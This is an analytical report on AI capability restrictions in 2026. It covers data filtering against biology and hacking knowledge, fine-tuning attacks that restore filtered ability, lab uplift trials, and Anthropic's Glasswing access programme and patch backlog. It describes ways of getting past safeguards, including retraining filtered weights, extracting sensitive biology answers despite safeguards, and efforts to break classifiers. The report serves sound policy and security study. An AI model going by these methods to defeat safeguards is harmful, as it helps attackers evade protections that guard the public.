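#### The cost of putting it back

The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The filtering remained effective for up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words), more than ten times as much training as the best earlier safeguards could withstand.

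Each attempt took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which almost anyone could afford to rent. O'Brien and colleagues expect the training material to be the main obstacle. Creating the public test and its accompanying documents cost other researchers more than $200,000, so they guess that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and considerable expert help to assemble suitable material. They admit that nobody knows how good the material would have to be.

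Needing an expert and tens of thousands of dollars would deter most of the opportunists in Commey's model. A state could easily afford this, or it could train its own unfiltered model instead. The cost may also have to be paid only once, because if one person restores the knowledge and publishes the altered weights, everyone else gets them free. A terrorist has little reason to publish them, but someone who objects to restrictions on principle might.

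The experiment shows that filtering makes attacks take more effort, but only for small models, one subject and the attacks the researchers tried. They point out that a better attack might succeed sooner. They did not test whether filtering works as well on much larger models, which might be able to work out some of the missing facts from the science left in the training data.

#### Information from outside

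Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and both filtered and unfiltered models did well when they could read the relevant abstract. Circuit breaking, a technique that disrupts a model's internal processing of dangerous subjects, did prevent models from using the supplied information, and it worked alongside filtering. But no defence the researchers tried withstood a combination of attacks.

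O'Brien and colleagues argue that an AI model adds little for someone who can already find the right document, because that person could read it themselves. This is convincing when a single abstract answers the question, but less so for a novice with 40 papers who doesn't know which ones matter or how they fit together. The test did not cover that situation.

The same weakness could be useful in a closed model. A developer could train one filtered model for everyone, then connect it to a library of sensitive papers only for vetted vaccine researchers. This would give them the knowledge without putting it in weights that someone might steal.

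### The viruses left out of Evo 2

The Arc Institute in California and its partners used the same approach on Evo 2, a DNA model they released with open weights in 2025. Evo 2 learned from genetic sequences instead of text, and it can predict the effects of mutations and generate new sequences. Its developers excluded from its training data the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi, but kept those of viruses that infect bacteria. Later tests showed that people with access to the weights could restore some of the missing ability.

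The exclusion also affects legitimate users. Evo 2 will probably be less helpful to a scientist predicting how a flu virus might change than to one studying bacteria. A developer could exclude fewer viruses, but models may learn something about human viruses from their relatives in other animals. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) compares these two options for models of proteins. The researchers trained one set of models on data without any virus families that infect eukaryotes, and another on data without the families that infect humans. They also checked whether the models got worse at predicting the families that stayed in the data, since that would hinder defenders' work on more than just the excluded viruses.

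### Removing hacking from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot used filtering on a commercial model in October 2026. While developing Kimi K3.1 Pro, the company noticed that the model kept getting better at exploiting software flaws as training continued. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company traced this to security material in the general data and security tasks among the model's exercises. It removed both before the open release but kept the ordinary programming tasks.

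Moonshot also trained a version without these cuts, which makes the effect of filtering easy to see. The company gave each version three attempts to exploit recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. A version succeeded if it could run arbitrary code on the target.

| Model | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
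| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

Filtering doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but the released model still solved four out of five tasks. Filtering cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3, whose hacking ability UK AISI / CAISI had assessed in July.

There are at least two likely reasons why filtering achieved less here than in the Deep Ignorance experiment. First, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as a further-trained version of Kimi K3, so the filter could not remove what K3 already knew. Second, hacking is harder to separate from harmless skills. A model that can work out why a program crashes has already done much of the work needed to exploit the crash, and no developer would remove debugging from a programming model. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best on precise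 facts found in a small number of documents, a description that fits virology better than programming.

Attackers can also switch to a different model. In the table's scores, reported by Constantin (2026) in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, DeepSeek's model did better than the released Kimi, so an attacker who finds Kimi too weak can download DeepSeek's model instead. A filter therefore can't add more to an attacker's costs than the price of switching to the next-best source. The same is true of filtering biology. Restoring a filtered model might cost $50,000, but an attacker would have no reason to pay that if an unfiltered model of similar quality were free.

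Moonshot wanted only to avoid an open-weight model that would advance what AI can do in hacking, and it believes that closed models public for at least three months were still ahead. It also argued that open access helps defenders, such as people checking old code that rarely gets a security review, but those defenders lose the same 9.5 points as attackers. If every developer of strong open-weight models made similar cuts, attackers would have no better model to switch to, but a single company's filter mostly affects people who use that company's model.

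### Novices in a laboratory

In Moonshot's test, the model carried out the attacks itself, so anyone who had the model nearly had the capability. A language model can't grow cells or handle a virus unless someone connects it to laboratory equipment. In most laboratories, it can only advise a person who does the work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports how much advice from AI models helped participants in the Active Site trial. The 153 participants came from the Boston area. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. From June to August 2025 they could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a well-equipped laboratory. The organisers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other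 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without their usual safety filters.

The five tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring genetic material. The organisers stated the goal of each task but gave no instructions. Participants had to pick their own materials from a list that included useless ones.

Only four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed the three central tasks, so we can learn little from comparing the groups. The results are compatible with AI making success anywhere from about a quarter as likely to 2.6 times as likely. If AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

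The partial results look better for AI. Cell growth succeeded for 69% of the AI group and 55% of the internet group, and the AI group took about six days less on average. The AI group also got further through nearly every stage of the work. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. If 10% of novices would complete a task without AI, about 14% would complete it with AI under the central estimate.

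This is consistent with Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument that written knowledge is not enough, and both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any one AI model, perhaps because a video can show technique. But growing cells, which people usually learn from someone experienced, turned out to be easier than the organisers had expected. Five novices also completed the central tasks without AI in about 150 hours. They had an equipped laboratory and supplied materials, and their tasks were separate and simplified. An attacker would have to arrange the laboratory and materials, then make the steps work together.

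#### Bad advice or clumsy hands

The trial's results could mean that novices can't follow good advice, or that the advice was bad. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) analyzes the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models to determine which. It concentrates on the DNA task, which began with choosing the right components and method, a step a person can do entirely on a computer.

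In the AI group, 29 people went into their final attempt with the right components and the right method, and 12 of them succeeded, so the success rate for the hands-on part was 41%. The original count made the hands-on work look very difficult because it compared those 12 successes with the 56 people, out of 60 who requested materials, who had asked for the right ones. Many of the 56 had requested several components and later used the wrong ones.

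If all 60 had started with a correct plan and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have succeeded instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. Even so, much of what looked like a lack of manual skill was a lack of good advice, which better models can provide. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly worded questions better.

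*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of work done entirely on computers, supports this reading. Researchers at Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities gave novices up to 13 hours for the longest problems. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts who lacked AI on three of the four problem sets that experts also attempted. The models often did better alone than with a novice, so novices were not using them to their full potential. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite the safeguards.

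#### What stronger models may change

Newer models may also help with problems that arise during an experiment, for instance when a novice can't tell from a blurry image whether the cells are healthy. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks that involve interpreting raw laboratory data. GPT-6 Astra did better on them than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, though models still fall short in some areas. Nobody appears to have repeated the full trial with models from 2026.

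Experts have a poor record of predicting the results of such trials. Before the results came out, biologists and superforecasters (people whose past forecasts were unusually accurate) expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group to complete the central tasks. Both figures were far too high, and so was the expected effect of AI.

Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* also reports that if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed, the forecasters would expect the chance of a human-caused outbreak to double. The risk of an outbreak would rise much less than novices' success in the laboratory, which makes sense because an attacker also needs a motive, materials, a place to work and enough luck not to get caught. Doubling is still a large increase, and withholding a model that helped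 novices this much would be far more valuable than withholding the models of mid-2025.

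## What defenders did with early access to a restricted AI model

Computer security has the fullest record of how defenders use a delay. In April 2026, Anthropic announced a model that it considered too good at hacking to sell, and gave it to a group of defenders instead.

### Why Anthropic held back Mythos Preview

According to Anthropic's 7 April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. In a few weeks it had found thousands of serious ones, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic didn't yet have safeguards good enough to block the model's most dangerous outputs. It also expected such abilities to spread before long, perhaps to people who would use them less carefully, and gave this as a reason for defenders to start at once.

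Eleven partners joined the project at its launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and many partners had already been using the model for several weeks. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model. It also gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse and which often depends on volunteers. In the announcement, Anthropic warned that defending the world's computer systems "might take years", while AI was likely to advance substantially within months.

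On 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. Techzine, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also had access. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other developers would have comparable models within six to 12 months. Less than three months later, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which could also build complete exploits without human help.

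### What the public could use, and when

Anthropic put a model of this class on general sale on 9 June, nine weeks after announcing the first one. It sold the model to the public as Claude Fable 5, with several safeguards against hacking, and to the Glasswing partners as Claude Mythos 5, without those safeguards.

The main safeguards on Fable 5 are classifiers, separate AI systems that detect requests about hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation and pass them to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic deliberately made the classifiers broad, so they also catch some harmless requests. The company keeps records of customers' traffic for 30 days to look for attacks spread over many requests. Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a general way around the safeguards and didn't find one, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

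The public waited nine weeks for the model, but its hacking ability stayed restricted. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic had from the start made broader access conditional on better safeguards.

The US government interrupted the release three days later with its order about foreign nationals. DW reports that the government lifted the controls on 30 June, and that officials had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Fable 5 was back on sale worldwide on 1 July, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

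| Date in 2026 | Who gained or lost access |
|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations could use Mythos Preview |
| 2 June | About 150 more began to join them |
| 9 June | The public could use Fable 5, though not for hacking |
| 12 June | Everyone lost Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 1 July | The public regained Fable 5 |
| 21 August | Business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their own code |
| Late August | Anyone could download GLM-5.3, from Z.ai |
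| 6 October | Security teams could apply for one of three levels of access |

Under the August change, a customer of the scanning service receives a list of flaws and suggested repairs but can't give Mythos 5 instructions, so a criminal has little chance to steer it towards an attack. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes this as giving people the defensive results without the model.

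Under the October levels, the safeguards blocked Opus 5.5 on all 50 tasks in a hacking benchmark for an ordinary customer, on 46 for a customer with the lowest level of special access, and on none for a customer approved to test systems by attacking them. Without the blocks, the model completed 34 tasks, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). The newest version, Mythos 5.2, is still available only to vetted organisations.

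### From discovery to repair

After a software flaw is found, someone has to confirm that it is real, tell the program's maintainers, write a repair that doesn't break anything else and publish a new version. Users are protected only once they install it. Mythos Preview made finding flaws far quicker, but the later steps still depended heavily on people.

Large companies coped fairly well. The partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity by 22 May, according to a progress report also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which handles much of the internet's traffic, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 while testing the model on a new version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

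Open-source software was a different matter. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects itself, and the numbers fell sharply at almost every stage.

| Serious flaws in open-source software, 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| The model reported | 6,202 |
| People had checked | 1,752 |
| Checkers confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Checkers confirmed as both real and serious | 1,094 |
| Anthropic had told the maintainers about | 530 |
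| Maintainers had patched | 75 |

(The 530 include some reports that went to maintainers unchecked, at their own request.)

Anthropic gave three explanations for the 75. Maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and most of that time remained. Some maintainers had probably patched flaws without announcing it. Anthropic also admitted that it was adding work to an already overloaded system. Several maintainers said they were severely short of time, and some asked the company to slow down. Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks, but that average can't include flaws that are still unpatched, so it probably understates how long patching takes.

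#### The November figures

Five months later, the 90-day explanation mostly no longer applied. The table below covers flaws of every severity in open-source software. The May figures for reports and patches come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and the November figures come from *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026), an article on a German technology site.

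| Open-source flaws of every severity | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, from 6% to 12%. But the number of reported flaws without a patch tripled, because maintainers received about 3,500 new reports while they patched 532 flaws. At that rate of patching, they would need nearly four more years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic sent no more reports.

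All 1,596 reports from before 22 May had passed the 90-day mark by 20 August. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws in those reports, 967 of the reports would still have had no known patch in November. Some of these were surely mistaken or described flaws that someone else had already reported, so there were fewer open flaws than unpatched reports. Anthropic was right that more patches would arrive, but they arrived slowly.

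VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted only 217 fixes, and Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) repeated the figure in the trade press. Cornelißen explains that 217 is the number of entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, while 629 includes flaws that maintainers repaired without answering the report. The larger figure is the better measure of how much safer the software became. Still, VulnCheck's comparison over time is worrying whichever total is used. Between 8 September and 2 November, the ledger gained nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes.

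VulnCheck also found that entries marked as duplicates rose from two to more than 1,600 in those eight weeks. If other people were finding the same flaws, attackers could have been among them. A long delay between finding a flaw and repairing it uses up the defenders' head start, just as a rival's new model does.

#### Who has to do the checking

Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the queue held more than 29,000 possible flaws in October, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. The new service lets a project receive reports as soon as the model produces them, without human review. This removes the delay at Anthropic but leaves maintainers to check the reports. Anthropic recommends the service only to projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws.

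The maintainer of rclone, a program for copying files to online storage, said the project received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and then more than 40 in a single month, according to Willison (2026). Most of the reports were fairly good, an improvement on the invented bugs that AI models used to produce, but they take more work because somebody has to act on each one.

Results were worse for curl, a program for transferring data that runs on billions of devices. In May, its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, spent hours on five flaws that the model had labeled confirmed, and ended up with one, of low severity. VulnCheck reports that the curl project later rejected 19 of 34 published reports and confirmed six, all minor. Security researchers had already examined curl unusually closely, so the poor yield there doesn't mean other projects would see the same. By November, outside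 firms had checked 6,376 findings, about a sixth of the total, and judged 94% valid, though that figure includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers decline to fix. The model also exaggerates severity. In one comparison that Cornelißen cites, Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

Cornelißen runs a much smaller project that also searches open-source code with AI. He says that it has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects and that maintainers have fixed 80% of them. He credits this to checking every finding and sending evidence with it. A small project can choose responsive maintainers, so comparing its fix rate with a larger project's makes his methods look more effective than they are. His account still fits the rest of the record, in which maintainers' time was scarcer than flaws to report.

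#### Companies that own their code

Companies that could fix their own software patched flaws much faster than open-source maintainers did. In the three weeks before 22 May, customers of Anthropic's scanning product used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws, over three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched by November. Opus 4.7 was on general sale and weaker than the restricted model, but by this crude count, people who could repair the code themselves fixed more with it than maintainers fixed in open-source software with the restricted model. In terms of the head-start formula from Commey's model, the restriction gave defenders time, but how fast they deployed protection depended mostly on staff and on who owned the code.

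The partners' own results may be much larger. In October Anthropic said they had found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, and that it had verified another 5,500 in open-source software. It said more than 33,000 of these had been rated high or critical so far. The partners' figure comes from a survey that only some of them answered, and Anthropic believes the true total is at least five times higher. Outsiders can't check this, nor can they count the repairs, because companies usually patch their own products quietly.

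### After the patch

Publishing a patch puts users who haven't installed it in more danger, because anyone who compares the old and new versions of the program can see roughly where the flaw was. By custom, someone who finds a flaw waits about 45 days after a patch appears before giving details, so that users have time to update. AI models can now write an exploit in much less time than that. Axios reports that Mythos wrote one for a known flaw in Windows in 31 minutes.

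Open-source projects are also exposed because their repaired code is often public before the new version is ready for users. Anthropic studied 18 Firefox patches and found a median gap of 19 days between the public repair and the release that contained it. That is fast for the industry, where companies often take weeks or months to deal with a flaw. Ament and colleagues used this gap in their October study of GLM-5.3. An attacker who works from the public repair needs no restricted model and doesn't have to discover the flaw.

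This makes the totals harder to interpret. Suppose a volunteer patches a flaw in a program with a million users, and half of them update within a month. Half a million people are then safer, but the other half million still have the flaw, and anyone with a good enough open-weight model can now learn what the patch repaired. The number of patches doesn't show how many users are in each group.

The remedy is to ship and install patches faster. Mozilla has moved from monthly to roughly weekly minor updates, and Palo Alto Networks put more than five times its usual number of patches into one release. Epoch AI (2026) found that major organisations published about 1,550 serious flaws in June, more than three times the highest monthly figure before the Mythos announcement. This jump suggests that defenders did a great deal with the early months, but it doesn't show how much of the increase came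 from Glasswing rather than from OpenAI's similar programme or companies using ordinary models. Each flaw also gave users something to install. The Hacker News points out that AI-written patches, though faster, can introduce new flaws.

### Four complaints about the project

Bruce Schneier, a security writer, saw that the May figures listed many flaws but almost no patches. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) wrote that there was "something fishy about the data" and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it. Two months after the announcement, the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, counted 27 entries with published details out of 1,611.

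Anthropic says that publishing details before users have updated would help attackers. That is a good reason to withhold individual flaws, but a weaker one to withhold the aggregate data the Atlantic Council asked for, such as the kinds of flaws found, what it cost to find them, and how maintainers responded. VulnCheck and Cornelißen could argue over 217 and 629 fixes only because Anthropic publishes a ledger for open-source software. No comparable ledger exists for the partners, who account for most of the claimed findings.

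VulnCheck doubts that Mythos Preview was special, because AI had become good at finding flaws well before any one company's announcement. Anthropic partly agrees, writing in its May report that many public models could find large numbers of flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones, and were less effective at exploiting them. Mozilla's tenfold increase is evidence of a real improvement, but Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time. GPT-5.5 followed within weeks. If Mythos Preview was less unusual than Anthropic suggested, withholding it denied less to attackers, and early access helped the partners less.

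Other critics suspected a marketing campaign. *Behold Mythos!*, in the newsletter of the education company DeepLearning.AI, mentions this suspicion but describes selling both a restricted version and a public one as reasonable. Anthropic benefits when customers believe that its models are uniquely powerful, and it planned to charge partners for Mythos Preview once their free use ran out. VulnCheck also has a commercial interest, since it sells data about software flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws regardless of either company's interests, but Anthropic's interests are a reason to give more weight to repairs, which other people can confirm, than to its own totals of flaws found.

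#### Defenders left out

The most serious complaint is that too few defenders got access to the model. Anthropic invited about 200 organisations in two rounds. In June it wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need access to such tools, which means it had reached at most about one in a thousand of them.

Choosing widely used software partly makes up for this. If Microsoft repairs Windows, a dentist's office that installs the update benefits even if it has never heard of Glasswing. But many hospitals and water companies also run old or custom-built systems that no partner maintains, and repairs to other software don't fix those.

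Karan Saini, of the British open-technology group OpenUK, describes a related trend in which companies pool flaws that AI models find, develop fixes in private and send them to paying subscribers or vetted members before the public. The companies argue, fairly, that a published patch can be turned into an exploit within hours. But the arrangement best protects those who can pay, and a volunteer who maintains a program may learn of a flaw in its dependencies after a bank does.

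Anthropic has since widened access so that individuals, including independent researchers and open-source maintainers, can apply for the lowest level. The company also announced $35 million in credits for work on open-source security. Each step came either after the public release of GLM-5.3 or only a week before it, so the smallest defenders had little or no head start on that model.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

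Attackers caught up with some of this during the autumn. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, as CyberScoop recounts in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. The centre considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not a new kind of attack. It said ordinary good practice would have stopped nearly all of those it had seen.

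Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). In the spring it had received fewer than 200 a month, so the daily rate rose about eightfold. AI was probably involved in many of these cases. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-assisted campaigns had been hitting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October.

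The rise in attacks does not prove that withholding Mythos Preview failed or that it was wise, and its timing is consistent with both. Attacks increased soon after Z.ai published GLM-5.3, as one would expect if open weights had ended the defenders' head start. But criminals were also learning to use agents throughout the year, cheaper models kept appearing, and companies that expect AI attacks probably look harder for them and report more.

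If Anthropic had put the unrestricted model on sale in April, attackers would have had it about five months earlier, and so would every defender outside the chosen 200. The autumn figures don't show how either group would have behaved. They also don't show that the repairs were wasted. If most attackers get in through stolen passwords and old, unpatched flaws, then a new defect that Mythos found and Microsoft fixed would not have appeared in the statistics. VulnCheck emphasizes that criminals have exploited only two of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. That could be because the flaws were unimportant or because the patches arrived in time, and attackers ignore most published flaws anyway.

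Investigators could gather better evidence by recording how often attackers used a flaw that already had a patch, and which kind of model they had. Insurers could compare Glasswing members with similar companies that applied later. The comparison would have to account for members being larger and better protected to begin with, but it would measure the effect of early access much more directly than a national total does.

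In October Anthropic (2026) wrote that the partners had uncovered many flaws but "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". It had started to move its support from finding flaws to repairing them, and was sending engineers to organisations that run power grids, water systems and transport. If the NCSC is right about ordinary good practice, organisations can do much of the useful work in a defensive window without an advanced model. Between April and August, they could have turned on two-step logins, removed old accounts and installed existing updates.

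### How little a few months buy in biology

Fable 5 also passes most biology requests to a weaker model. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced groups that want chemical or biological weapons. Suppose restrictions like this also give defenders about five months before an open-weight model offers the same help. A software company can repair hundreds of flaws in that time, but people who defend against pandemics work on a longer timescale.

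Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set out a plan for them in *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022). He expected thousands of people would eventually be able to release a new pandemic virus. Like Toner, he wanted delay to give society time to prepare. To achieve it, he proposed a treaty against experiments that identify such viruses, liability for the institutions that run them, and universal screening of orders for synthetic DNA. To detect an attack, he wanted laboratories to sequence all the genetic material in samples from places such as sewers and airports, and look for anything growing exponentially. For defence, he relied mainly on protective equipment and lights that kill germs in the air.

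Vaccines come low on Esvelt's list because they take too long. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain began vaccinating the public almost eleven months later. Governments and the vaccine coalition CEPI now aim to have a vaccine ready for its first approval within 100 days of recognising a new threat. Even that might be too slow. He pointed out that the Omicron variant infected about a quarter of Americans within 100 days of its discovery.

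A vaccine developer also can't use the replication lag the way Mozilla did. Mozilla could examine its faulty code in April and repair it before anyone attacked. A vaccine developer doesn't know which virus an attacker will choose, so work on the specific vaccine starts only after the outbreak. Before an outbreak, governments can prepare factories, test vaccines against whole families of viruses and agree on how to run trials, all of which take years.

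#### Screening and protective equipment

DNA screening looks like the measure best suited to a short window. The software exists, and many suppliers already compare orders with lists of dangerous sequences and check who their customers are. A supplier that doesn't screen could probably start within months. Esvelt, who helped found a free screening service, estimated that secure and universal screening could reduce unauthorised access more than a hundredfold.

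Making every supplier screen takes much longer. In April 2024 the White House issued a screening framework for buyers with federal funding. President Trump's order of May 2025 gave officials 90 days to revise or replace it, and they missed the deadline. The European Commission proposed binding rules in December 2025, but European laws usually take a year or more to negotiate and then more time to take effect. The last few companies to comply matter most, because an attacker needs only one careless supplier.

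The great advantage of protective equipment is that a good respirator works against a virus nobody has seen before. Governments can buy equipment in advance and keep it for years, but they can't buy much of it in a hurry. 3M roughly quadrupled its American output of N95 masks in 2020, but that took most of the year, and hospitals ran short in the meantime. Fitting germ-killing lights in schools, offices and trains would take even longer, and researchers are still studying how safe they are over many years of exposure.

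A lag of five months is too short to build any of these defences from nothing, but it can help if the work has already started. Suppose a government needs two years to equip its essential workers with respirators, and without restrictions anyone could download a dangerously capable model in 18 months. If the government starts today, the workers will be unprotected for six months after the model appears. Delaying the model's release by five months would cut that to one month. If the government doesn't order the respirators until the model appears, the workers will be unprotected for two years with or without the delay.

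## Whether restrictions move capability to less careful actors

A restriction can leave even a government that uses the delay well worse off if the restricted work passes to less careful people. People who make this argument may mean any of four effects. A laboratory abroad may take up research that a funder at home refuses. Customers may leave a restricted product for one with weaker safeguards. A rival may spend more to make its own version. Or the work may not move at all, and careful defenders go without it.

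Each effect needs its own evidence, and each has a look-alike that restriction didn't cause.

| Effect | Data that would show it | What could look the same |
|---|---|---|
| Work moves abroad | Yearly output at home and abroad, compared with a similar field that nobody restricted | Research was growing faster abroad anyway |
| Customers switch | Use of each product before and after the restriction, at steady prices | The other product became cheaper or better |
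| Rivals invest more | Spending on substitutes, compared with the rival's earlier plans | The rival had already decided to build its own |
| Defenders go without | How often defenders and attackers get refusals for similar requests | Defenders preferred another tool for privacy or cost |

### Scientists who lost federal money

The best data on work moving abroad come from the dispute over US funding for human embryonic stem cell research. On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush, who objected to the destruction of embryos, announced that federal money could pay for this research only if the cell lines already existed. Private donors, companies and individual states could still fund any of it, though a scientist who took both federal and other money had to keep two physically separate laboratories. The case shows how scientists respond when a large funder sets limits that many of them think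 are wrong. It is weaker evidence of how they respond to limits on research they themselves consider dangerous.

Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, measured the response through citations. They counted the later papers that cited 16 founding papers on human embryonic stem cells and, separately, 51 on RNA interference, a way of silencing genes that also took off in the United States in 1998 but faced no such limits. For each field, they separated citing papers led from the United States from those led from elsewhere. The RNA interference papers give an estimate of how the American share would have changed without the limits, as science spread around the world.

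American stem-cell work fell short of that trend by about 51% in 2001, 59% in 2002 and 2003, and 29% from 2004 to 2007. By 2007 the gap was no longer statistically detectable. The top 25 research universities recovered almost completely after 2003, but other American institutions recovered only in part. Harvard founded a stem-cell institute in 2004 and had raised about $50 million in donations for it by 2006, which few universities could match. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell behind only in 2001.

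These percentages compare American output with foreign output, so a project that moves abroad counts twice. Suppose Americans and foreigners would each have published 100 papers, but 25 of the American projects went abroad. The ratio would be 75 to 125, a shortfall of 40%, although American work had fallen by only a quarter and the world total hadn't changed. Furman and colleagues also can't fully separate the policy's effect from that of the uncertainty that preceded it. The shortfall was already large in 2001, when most papers came from work begun before August.

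Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, counted 1,847 papers on these cells up to 2010 and found no significant overall loss. Americans had a 34% share, the same as in RNA interference. The two studies can be reconciled because scientists published only 42 papers on these cells in the first five years after the founding study of 1998, so even a severe early slump would barely affect a total that runs to 2010.

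But the research did move. American states provided $250 million for it in 2007, and it became concentrated in a few of them, with California producing 30% of the publications. American scientists also worked with partners in permissive countries 3.9 times as often as with partners in restrictive ones, compared with 1.5 times in the unrestricted fields. Scientists in China, India and Brazil told another researcher that American reluctance had given them an opportunity. This is direct, though anecdotal, evidence that a restriction can encourage rivals to invest.

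National laws had a much larger effect than the limits on federal money. Countries that restricted the research itself, such as Germany and Italy, produced 11% of the stem-cell papers but 25% of those on RNA interference. The July 2026 American policy on high-risk research mainly limits federal money, so if this precedent holds, well-connected laboratories will find other funders within a few years.

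That expectation may be too pessimistic. Furman and colleagues think scientists are most likely to get around a funding rule when the field is exciting, other money is available and they disagree with the reason for the rule. Stem-cell research met all three conditions. Gain-of-function research has few private backers, and many biologists share the concerns about it. Frontier AI, however, has more private funding than either field.

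Neither study measured whether the work moved to less careful people, and a count of papers does not show how careful the researchers were. Britain, which came second to the United States in publications, requires a licence for every project that uses human embryos. South Korea's most famous team fabricated its results and used eggs from its own junior researchers, though there is no sign that American policy had anything to do with it.

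### Security rules for dangerous pathogens

The select-agent rules are a closer precedent because their purpose was biosecurity and they applied regardless of who funded the research. After the anthrax letters, laws passed in 2001 and 2002 required American laboratories holding any of the listed dangerous pathogens and toxins to register, tighten security and put staff through background checks. Some scientists predicted that their colleagues would leave the field.

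Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT act and the 2002 bioterrorism preparedness act*, compared the scientific literature on anthrax and Ebola before and after the laws, using *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common bacterium that wasn't on the list of restricted agents, as a control. They found more papers, more authors and more collaboration between organisations after 2002. CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show that the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism* (2010) reported that there was no mass exodus of American scientists, and that the US Army's laboratories worked with outsiders much more than before. But turnover among authors was higher than in the control field.

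The evidence on foreign partners is mixed. Joint papers with foreign scientists increased for Ebola. They decreased for anthrax, but only in research that did not involve holding live, virulent bacteria. The rules mainly restricted who could hold such bacteria, so if they had driven foreigners away, one would expect the decrease to be in research that did involve holding them. In interviews, scientists said that their partnerships had survived but that sending samples, particularly abroad, had become much slower.

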